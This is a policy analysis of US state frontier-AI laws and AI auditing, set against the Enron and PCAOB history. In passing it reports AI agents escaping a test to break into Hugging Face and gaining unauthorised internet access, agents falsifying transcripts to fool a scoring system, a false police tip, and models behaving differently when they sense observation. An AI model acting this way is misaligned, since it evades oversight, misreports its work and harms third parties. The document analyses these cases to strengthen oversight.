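California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

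Outside analysts estimated in October 2025 that only a few models exceeded the computing threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. The think tank expected models from other major laboratories to exceed it soon, and warned that models below the threshold, such as those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, may still pose risks.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it | Evidence of a breach |
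|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and review it every year | Large developers | No framework on the website, or one that skips a required subject |
| Follow the framework | Large developers | Internal records that contradict it |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | All frontier developers, with risk summaries from large ones | A release without a report |
| Send the state summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models | Large developers | A missing summary, which the public cannot see |
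| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them | All frontier developers | An internal record of an incident that the state never heard about |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Records showing that the company knew better |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

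Only California's Attorney General can sue over a breach of SB 53, and the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. By comparison, the EU's 3 percent limit for providers of general-purpose models would allow a fine of $1.5 billion for a company with revenues of $50 billion. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, which is also unclear in New York City's hiring law. Its penalty clause names only large developers, so a start-up that trains a frontier model must report incidents but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't.

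### Rules that a company writes for itself

A framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. The statute requires a company to describe how it "approaches" standards and the use of third parties, and a company could answer that it uses no third parties. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* overstates these requirements by saying that frameworks must show alignment with international standards and include independent assessments.

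The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) told legislators shortly before the bill passed that it "does not prescribe any particular standards". ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) adds that, under the bill, a company could openly declare that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks them unimportant.

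Suppose two large developers publish frameworks with different rules on hacking tests.

- The first company writes: "Before each test, the head of security shall sign a record that the test environment has no route to the internet. The company shall keep the record for three years."
- The second writes: "We take a risk-based approach to isolating our tests and continually strive to improve it."

AI agents then escape from a test at each company, and the Attorney General's staff obtain the files. At the first company, the staff find no signature for that test, so the company has broken its framework and may owe up to $1 million. At the second, they would struggle to name anything the company failed to do, even if it never checked the test environment.

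Companies can therefore write auditable criteria if they choose to. SB 53 made the frameworks binding without requiring that precision, which gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to delete the sentence about the signature. Because the frameworks are public, customers, journalists and rival companies can compare them and criticise the vague ones. Companies had published frameworks before SB 53, so this pressure already existed, but the law added a legal risk to being precise. Legislators could reduce the problem without writing safety rules themselves, by requiring companies to name a responsible person, a threshold and a record for each commitment in a framework.

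A large developer can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. ARI objects that a company can discard a commitment simply by publishing an updated policy. The 30-day period may even let a company act on a change before publishing it. For example, a company could relax a rule on 1 March, run a test under the relaxed rule on 10 March and publish the new version on 30 March. The Attorney General could argue that the company still had to follow the version on its website at the time of the test, and a court would have to decide.

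The duty to justify changes is still useful. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules because of the attack on Hugging Face. If the company makes a material change to its framework, it will have to explain the change publicly.

### Trust without much verification

SB 53 does not require anyone to regularly check a company's framework against its records, and even a precise framework is of little use without such checks. The state's Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but the Act gives it no power to inspect a laboratory. ARI expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

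An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030. The Assembly committee lists the removal of this requirement and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. In the final version, risk assessments of models that companies use internally are also no longer public. The state receives only summaries, which it must keep confidential.

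Whistleblowers can fill part of the gap. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report dangers or violations. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it excludes contractors. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the Act or that a catastrophic risk creates a "specific and substantial danger". An OpenAI engineer who worried in June 2026 that agents could break into another company's systems might have met neither the job requirement nor the belief requirement. An older California law does protect employees who report other kinds of lawbreaking.

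The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) takes a more favourable view of SB 53. It argues that rules written too early may entrench bad policy, while rules written too late may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 addresses this problem by letting companies, which have most of the technical knowledge, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies then verify what the companies report. Singer and colleagues call the law "a critical first step" and want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government hears about serious incidents.

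Some of the contributors have a stake in this assessment. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the state working group that first proposed the approach and has since joined Anthropic. Another author now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

The working group put more emphasis on verification than the law that followed. ARI quotes the group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), as finding that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent verification is necessary. ARI's criticism is stronger than Carnegie's defence on this point, since SB 53 requires companies to supply evidence but gives the state few ways to test it. Singer and colleagues are right, though, that publication has to come first, because an auditor cannot hold a company to a framework that nobody has seen.

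Others object that states should not regulate frontier AI at all. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the federal government has actively opposed such state laws because it fears that overregulation will hold back AI development. This objection is weak against SB 53 alone, because the law applies mainly to very large companies, most of which already had frameworks. It becomes stronger as more states set their own definitions and deadlines. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by allowing the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with equivalent or stricter federal rules on incident reporting.

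### Why the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law

SB 53 faced its first serious test six months after it took effect, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

A developer has to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", a term whose definition depends partly on that of "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's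 control.

1. **Someone tampers with or steals a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or injury.** The agents took Hugging Face's code and data, and nobody was physically hurt.
2. **A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.** The agents did carry out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight, but the reported damage was nowhere near $1 billion.
3. **A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.** OpenAI lost control of its agents, but again nobody was hurt.
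4. **A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.** This category does not apply when the developer designed an evaluation to provoke the deception.

The Assembly committee notes that legislators had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that actually cause harm. Without that change, the third category might well have covered the attack.

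The fourth category requires no injury, and the state's position on it is open to dispute. Some agents had falsified their transcripts to fool the scoring system. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for evaluations probably would not apply. But someone would still have to decide whether the agents were deceiving OpenAI to subvert its monitoring, and whether their behaviour showed a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe. The law sets no threshold for "materially", and the company first decides whether to report. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, considers it unclear whether the attack was reportable, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

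A duty to report the attack would not have prevented it, and OpenAI disclosed it well within 15 days of discovering it. An earlier report might have helped if the law had covered the warnings that came before the attack.

| What OpenAI noticed | Date | Last day for a report under a 15-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reaching the internet without permission | 26 May | 10 June |
| A security alarm in the research environment | 27 June | 12 July |
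| Agents in control of an internal system | 5 July | 20 July |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, so only a report on the May warning would have been due before the attack began. The Office of Emergency Services could then have asked questions, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop a test. ARI pointed out in 2025 that the law does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found, even a substantial one. The law also does not require a developer to warn the victim, and incident reports are exempt from public records requests.

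### Proposals to amend SB 53

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August 2026 it called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major laboratory to request changes to the law. OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover models that are still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It would define these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

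Extending SB 53 to training makes sense because a model may become dangerous before its training has used 10²⁶ operations. But SB 53 already applies to models that a company uses only internally, and its incident form includes a question about internal use. The Hugging Face attack was not covered mainly because the law's threshold for harm is so high.

OpenAI's definition would fix that for an attack like its own, since the agents took private code. It would probably not cover the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, which involved no security breach or confidential information. It would also not cover the three warnings at OpenAI unless the agents' conduct threatened another company, because what staff noticed involved OpenAI's own systems and an unauthorised internet connection. A law that requires reports only of threats to third parties would still not require companies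 to report such early signs.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has argued since the attack that Newsom was wrong to veto Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill included baseline safety standards and a way to shut models down. Wiener now supports lowering the threshold in SB 53.

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 in December 2026. The bill would reduce the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, and would let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. The lower threshold alone would not have made the Hugging Face attack reportable as a catastrophe, because the attack injured nobody, but it would make it easier to show that deceptive behaviour had increased the risk of a catastrophe. Lost Coast Outpost reports that the bill would also require companies to disclose incidents like the attack.

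The legislature can start considering the bill in January 2027 and had not amended SB 53 as of early December. Newsom has moved towards stricter rules too, although he still says his veto was right at the time. In September he signed an executive order asking experts to consider independent audits and a shutoff for dangerous models, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* reports that he planned another order to let state agencies start preparing for new laws before they pass.

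### New York's outside standard and what became of it

In 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which was stricter than California's law. ARI describes the version it passed as requiring companies to have reasonable safety protocols and to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. "Reasonable" is no easier for an auditor to measure than a doctor's duty to act in a patient's best interests. But a court could have judged a company against what a careful developer would do, and the company could not have lowered that standard by editing its own framework. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) compared the two while the New York bill awaited signature and concluded that California had traded away safety and liability provisions.

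New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and set it at $3 million for later ones. The terms she announced also differ usefully from California's by requiring developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred and by creating an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

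A 72-hour deadline could make a practical difference. If OpenAI had been obliged to report the takeover of its internal system on 5 July, New York's deadline would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face. California's would have fallen a week after the attack. The new office would still have needed enough expert staff to understand the report and respond within those three days.

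### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone furthest on verification. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in 2026, requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that offered input on the bill, reports that the law also sets rules on access, record-keeping and publishing the results. As in California, developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, update it every year and publish a report before they release a new model.

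The audit provides the regular comparison that California's law lacks. In the example of the two frameworks, an auditor could find the missing signature even if no agent had escaped and no employee had complained. Outsiders would also learn more from publication than they do from an ISO certificate.

A yearly audit is too slow to catch a danger that develops within weeks, as OpenAI's did. It is useful for finding weak procedures beforehand, such as alarms that nobody connects.

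However, the auditor may still have only the company's framework to work from, and even an outsider cannot check compliance with a vague commitment. One solution is for the auditor to judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, as well as whether the company follows them. Anthropic proposed something like this in June 2026, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Independent evaluators would see a developer's unredacted risk report, ask questions and test its most capable models. They would then publish a review of the report's rigour and redactions, including any disagreement about the level of risk.

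Such a review is more like an ethics committee's work than an audit, and it needs an expert willing to contradict a powerful company. Combining the review with an audit would be sensible, because an auditor can establish that a required signature is missing, but it takes a reviewer to object if the framework never required one.

### Who may audit a frontier developer

California passed two laws on who may carry out AI audits, and Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026.

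SB 813 creates a category of approved auditors called independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors can apply, what qualifies them and when to suspend them. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), tells the agency to consider auditors' technical expertise, methods and conflicts of interest. An approved organisation may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the payment must not depend on the result. It must also reach its conclusions free from the company's control. OpenAI's power to redact METR and Redwood's report might conflict with that condition.

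SB 813 does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework "voluntary". Companies may still choose an audit because the law makes it relevant, but not conclusive, evidence if someone later sues them over harm their system caused.

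CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier version of the bill under which courts would have presumed that developers of certified models had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have rewarded companies for seeking certification, but it would also have made it harder for victims to win compensation if the certifier had been careless. Legislators therefore had a good reason to drop the presumption.

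Another abandoned proposal, still in the bill in the summer of 2026, would have been more useful. It created a state commission to write standards for AI auditors to apply, including minimum standards for compliance with state law. The final law keeps working groups of engineers and safety experts to help identify standards, but it mainly sets criteria for the auditors. California will therefore decide who is qualified to audit developers before it sets the standards they must meet.

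AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. The Government Operations Agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. METR and Redwood's investigation would probably not have qualified, since it examined what agents did rather than OpenAI's legal compliance.

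Registered auditors must sign and date a statement that they followed the law's rules. They may not audit a company if a financial or personal interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Accountants follow partly separate rules under their own licensing board.

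The rule on auditors taking jobs with clients became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law forbids them to seek or accept a job with the client only while they take part in the audit. An auditor could therefore sign a favourable report and immediately apply for a job with the client, unless the general rule on conflicts of interest prevents it.

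Virginia's HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how to license independent verification organisations and to recommend legislation. The state has not yet created a licence or a register. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026, not amended | Makes published frameworks binding |
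| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Faster incident reports and a dedicated state office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in 2026 | Requires a yearly independent audit |
| California SB 813 | Signed, with criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Approves expert auditors, but requires no audits |
| California AB 1405 | Signed, with a register due by 1 January 2029 | Bars unregistered auditors from covered audits |
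| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in 2026, study under way | May lead to licences for auditors |

Illinois has made audits compulsory before California has approved or registered any auditors. In the meantime, developers will choose among firms whose competence no state has checked, as employers do under New York City's hiring law. California should have approved and registered auditors by 2029, but it will not require frontier developers to be audited unless legislators change SB 53.

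## What moves a guideline toward enforceable practice

The lack of state-approved auditors is one of several gaps in enforcement across the seven cases.

| Case | Who writes the criteria | Who checks | Who pays the checker | What the checker can see | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on people | The US government; in Zurich, the university | An ethics committee, before the study | The university | The plan; US boards may also observe the research | Suspended research and lost funding in the US; a warning in Zurich |
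| Research on possibly conscious AI | Butlin and Lappas | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing |
| White House accord | Each company, within four broad layers | An auditor the company hires | The company | Whatever the company agrees to show | No announced penalty |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC for the process, the company for most thresholds | A certification body | The company | Records, staff and samples within the chosen scope | Suspension or loss of the certificate |
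| New York City's hiring law | The city | An outside auditor, then a city department | The employer or vendor; the city pays its own staff | Mostly what the employer or vendor supplies | A daily fine for a missing audit, nothing for a bad result |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Legislators and standards bodies | Usually the provider itself; regulators can follow up | The provider; public budgets pay regulators | Regulators can demand documents and logs | Fines, mostly from December 2027 |
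| State frontier AI laws | Mostly the developer | In Illinois, a yearly outside auditor; in California, nobody regularly | In Illinois, the developer | In Illinois, what the law's access rules allow | In California, up to $1 million per violation |

When a company uses an outside auditor, it normally pays for the audit and usually chooses the auditor. A fine also has little effect if the company writes the criteria or decides what the people checking it can see.

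### What guidelines need

A guideline works only if people notice that it applies to them, and training can help them notice. Since 2000, the US National Institutes of Health has required key researchers on the human studies it funds to learn how to protect participants. Training probably changes little by itself, since the ACM's code of ethics barely affected software engineers' decisions in a study Mittelstadt cites. Review before an experiment adds a reader who has less at stake than the experimenter, but it helps only if that reader can refuse permission.

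Funders and publishers can require review without a new law. In 2004, editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish a clinical trial only if the researchers had entered it in a public register before recruiting patients. Between May and October 2005, as the rule took effect, the number of trials on the main US register rose from 13,153 to 22,714. AI conferences could similarly require researchers who experiment on people to register their plan and the review committee's decision before the study starts. Readers could then compare the finished paper with the original plan.

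A company that neither publishes its experiments nor applies for grants can ignore such conditions, and much of the work inside AI developers is neither published nor grant-funded. There, a guideline depends on employees willing to report colleagues who ignore it. They need legal protection that covers contractors and any honest report that the company has broken its own published policy. California's SB 53 protects a much smaller group.

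### What auditable standards need as well

An auditable standard benefits from all of these supports, but it also needs criteria that nobody can change once the audit has begun. Otherwise a company could adjust the standard to fit the result.

Auditors have to be competent, which is a demanding requirement in AI. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. He also thinks auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless to them as none. A law or contract should therefore guarantee interviews as well as files.

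Someone must also be required to fix what auditors find. In Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that outside testers can spot a flaw but cannot change a company's behaviour unless repairs are mandatory and someone tells affected people outside the company about failed checks.

Finally, the sanction has to be outside the company's control. Anthropic's self-imposed ban on live internet access in its evaluations does not meet this condition.

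One missing condition can defeat the others, as New York City found when it could not tell which employers its hiring law covered.

### Seven steps from a guideline to an enforced rule

Nobody can put all these conditions in place at once, so the order matters. For example, a stop rule that would have suited OpenAI's hacking test halts a run after unplanned access until someone outside the testing team signs off. A regulator or industry body could make this rule enforceable as follows (the numbers are invented).

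1. Choose the clauses that can be checked. The stop rule qualifies. "Teams should take warnings seriously" does not, so it remains a guideline for reviewers to apply.
2. Pilot them. Two auditors separately apply the draft to the same 50 past alarms. If they disagree about 15, the drafters rewrite it. If the rule would have halted 40 harmless runs, they narrow it, because staff who sign for false alarms every day will stop reading what they sign.
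3. Fix the records. The company logs each alarm, the decision and the name of the person who made it, in storage that neither the agents nor the testing team can edit.
4. Qualify the auditors. Candidates examine a practice file containing 20 planted violations, and those who miss more than two have to train further.
5. Attach a consequence. After one missing signature, the company has 30 days to repair its procedure. After repeated failures, the regulator suspends the company's hacking tests. A falsified log brings a fine.
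6. Oversee the auditors. A separate body re-examines one file in ten, and the auditors do not know beforehand which ones.
7. Revise on a schedule. The drafters review the rule every year and after any serious incident that it failed to catch.

The consequence comes after the pilot because companies would have good grounds to contest a fine if two auditors read the rule differently. Auditors come after records because they would otherwise have little to examine. The White House timetable departs from this order by putting auditors before standards.

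*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* also recommends moving in phases from the frameworks that developers already publish to full regulation under an independent body with legal authority to set and enforce standards. Possible enforcement measures include fines and licences before release.

The power to stop an immediate danger should not have to wait for these steps. Under the SAFE AI Act, a draft federal bill, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

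### How audits fail

An audit can be accurate about everything it examines and still mislead people about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error and describes four ways it happens.

- The auditor examines the company's best-known product and misses a riskier one. An audit of ChatGPT, for instance, would have missed the unreleased model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.
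- The company changes the system after the audit, perhaps by relaxing a filter or giving the model a new tool.
- Each component is safe alone, but the combination is not. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help with them when another program splits the work into innocent-looking steps.
- The company protects its public service well and its internal systems badly, so a thief could copy the model and run it without the safeguards.

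Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

The next problem is that the audited party pays the auditor, and the experimental evidence on this comes from outside AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors reported 7 percent of factories over the limit for particulates, while independent re-tests found 59 percent. For about half the factories, the researchers then assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and re-tested some of their readings. Auditors under this system were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories cut their emissions. Because the researchers changed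 several things at once, the result does not show how much of the effect was due to payment alone.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a similar arrangement for AI. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign auditors to companies. But the fees would be "opt-in", and companies with something to hide have the most reason to stay out. Random assignment also works better with hundreds of local pollution auditors than with the few organisations that can currently examine a frontier model.

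Box-ticking is harder to prevent because it often starts with a reasonable wish for consistency. Brundage and colleagues observe that auditors easily drift towards what is easiest to check rather than what is riskiest. An auditor can easily report a missing document, but has to argue that a decision was bad when the file is complete. Auditors can resist this drift by choosing their own samples and following a few cases from start to finish, though a fixed-price audit may not allow enough time.

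People also learn to game a measure once something depends on it, and AI models can do so too. Krywko describes research in which Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to work at an AI laboratory. The differences were small on average, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says that newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person. Chiodo would sample a model's behaviour when it has not detected that it is being observed. Steinhardt doubts the value of having people review random interactions, because it does not help anticipate new problems. An auditor probably needs both random samples and purpose-built tests.

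### Arthur Andersen, Enron and the PCAOB

Accountants have already experienced most of these failures. Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after it admitted overstating its profits by nearly $600 million since 1997. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved Enron's accounts every year.

Enron had hidden debt in partnerships, and one of the rules governing them was precise. A company could keep such a partnership off its balance sheet if, among other conditions, outsiders supplied at least 3 percent of the capital and that money was at risk. The organisers of one partnership, Chewco, borrowed about $11 million from Barclays to meet the threshold. But they also set aside $6.6 million to secure the loans, so much of the outside money was never at risk and Chewco failed the test. Andersen said Enron had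 not told it about this arrangement. In other partnerships, outsiders formally supplied the 3 percent while Enron kept nearly all the risk.

Andersen had reasons not to question Enron too closely. Enron paid the firm $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen had also taken over some of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work, and its staff had permanent offices in Enron's building. When one of Andersen's accounting specialists objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

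The big accounting firms used to review one another, and Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable review at about the time Enron collapsed. Andersen employees had shredded Enron documents as federal investigators began asking about the company. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it soon stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

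The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board is a private non-profit, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, appoints its members and approves its rules. Mandatory fees on listed companies provide most of its funding. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and others at least every three years, and it can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. When inspectors criticise a firm's quality controls, the board publishes the criticism only if the firm fails to fix the problem within 12 months. The Act also bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and puts a committee of each company's independent directors in charge of hiring its auditor.

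The results are mixed. In 2024, inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 39 percent of the audits they examined, down from 46 percent the year before. Inspectors pick many risky audits, so the overall rate is probably lower. Board employees also leaked confidential lists of upcoming inspections to KPMG, whose staff used them to improve the files for those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Still, people outside the profession now inspect audits, and the public can read how often auditors fail.

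Andersen's collapse left four very large accounting firms, and regulators have since had to consider what would happen if they destroyed another. AI has even fewer capable auditors. If regulators can punish a careless auditor only by removing it from the market, they may never dare to act, so they also need fines, temporary bans and compulsory retraining.

### Four proposals for AI

Brundage and colleagues propose an AI equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. This "auditor of auditors" could revoke accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also propose four assurance levels to show readers how much confidence an audit supports.

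| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the audit can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system and a little internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | At least several months | Key systems in more depth, internal records and staff interviews | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
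| 3. High | Several years | Every model, process and decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Everything, including hardware, with inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Possibly several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they judged level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They call their cost estimates highly uncertain. A level measures the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety, so an auditor could be very sure that a company's safeguards are poor.

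These labels would help with the White House accord, which does not specify how deep its external audits must go. If companies had to state the level of an audit, customers would know how much to rely on its result. The label would still not specify what the auditor should require of the company.

Manheim and colleagues propose an audit standards board that would set those requirements and keep them up to date. They want the board to consider data collection, training and safety culture as well as finished models. Aviation regulators assess safety culture partly by asking employees how seriously their employer takes safety. People harmed by AI systems would help decide what auditors examine.

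Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, also wants an independent board, but mainly to keep the White House from controlling AI standards. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that since the Supreme Court's June decision in Trump v. Slaughter, the president can dismiss the head of almost any federal agency. He points to the international accounting board, which began in 1973 as a group of professional bodies. In 2001 its members became full-time and gave up their ties to accounting firms, and a foundation they do not control now pays them. Public regulators can veto appointments to the board but do not write the standards.

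The design is attractive, but Enron prepared its accounts under the rules of an American board that was already formally independent. The board's independence did not ensure that the 3 percent rule was good or that Andersen applied it properly. Companies also follow accounting standards because governments require them to. An AI board would need the same backing, so Gadinis's proposal reduces the government's role but cannot remove it.

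Several AI companies prefer a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body in July 2026. Rubio-Licht reports that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test models before release. Such a body would have the companies' technical knowledge and could probably change its tests faster than a legislature could.

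But FINRA's powers depend on features that an AI version might lack. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and the SEC supervises FINRA and must approve its rules. FINRA also has thousands of member firms, so it can expel one without endangering its budget. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), counts roughly five frontier laboratories. A body funded by fees from five companies would struggle to stop the largest from releasing a model. According to Gadinis, the US Treasury wants a version that reports to one of its officials, which would reduce this dependence on the industry but increase the president's influence.

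The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards before internal use or release. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of three federal bills. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes it as a minimum that states could exceed. The bill has one Republican sponsor so far.

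Resident evaluators would have the access that METR and Redwood lacked, but they might become too friendly with the people they inspect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed embedding outside evaluators, and Krywko quotes the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calling that "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Andersen's offices in Enron's building support her concern, although Andersen's staff also depended on Enron's fees, which government evaluators would not. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed inspectors at power plants, and it limits how many years they stay at one site. AI evaluators could rotate every year or two, though they would then know less about the company.

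Other federal proposals rely on licensed private verifiers. A House draft from June 2026 would require large developers to submit to third-party audits or face civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI notes that the draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office now within NIST, $100 million a year and put it in charge of the scheme. A framework from OpenAI also relies on private assessors. Commenting on that framework, the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with so few laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. It also notes that under the framework CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

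For the few companies at the frontier, government evaluators seem the better choice, because the cost is small for a state and private verifiers would depend on very few customers. Gadinis's worry about political control still applies, but Congress could reduce it by requiring evaluators to publish their findings, with redactions for security, and by letting a privately run standards board write the test methods. A president who wanted a favourable result would then at least have to overrule a published finding.

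### Whether it is too early for standards

Manheim and colleagues argue that writing fixed audit standards for AI is "actively harmful", because the standards multiply, contradict one another and soon go out of date. In less than a year, ChatGPT switched to a more capable underlying model and then gained image functions. A model's risks can also change when other technology improves. A model that can write code may pose no biological risk until somebody builds better software for designing organisms, and an audit from the previous year would not cover that risk.

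A supporter of licensed verifiers writes in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that researchers can learn a lot by attacking a model but cannot say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. A legislature that set a pass mark now would therefore be guessing.

The 3 percent rule in American accounting was a bad guess that lasted more than a decade. Accountants took the figure from guidance on certain leases around 1990 and extended it to other kinds of partnership. They replaced it only in 2003, after Enron collapsed, by which time companies had arranged billions of dollars of debt around it.

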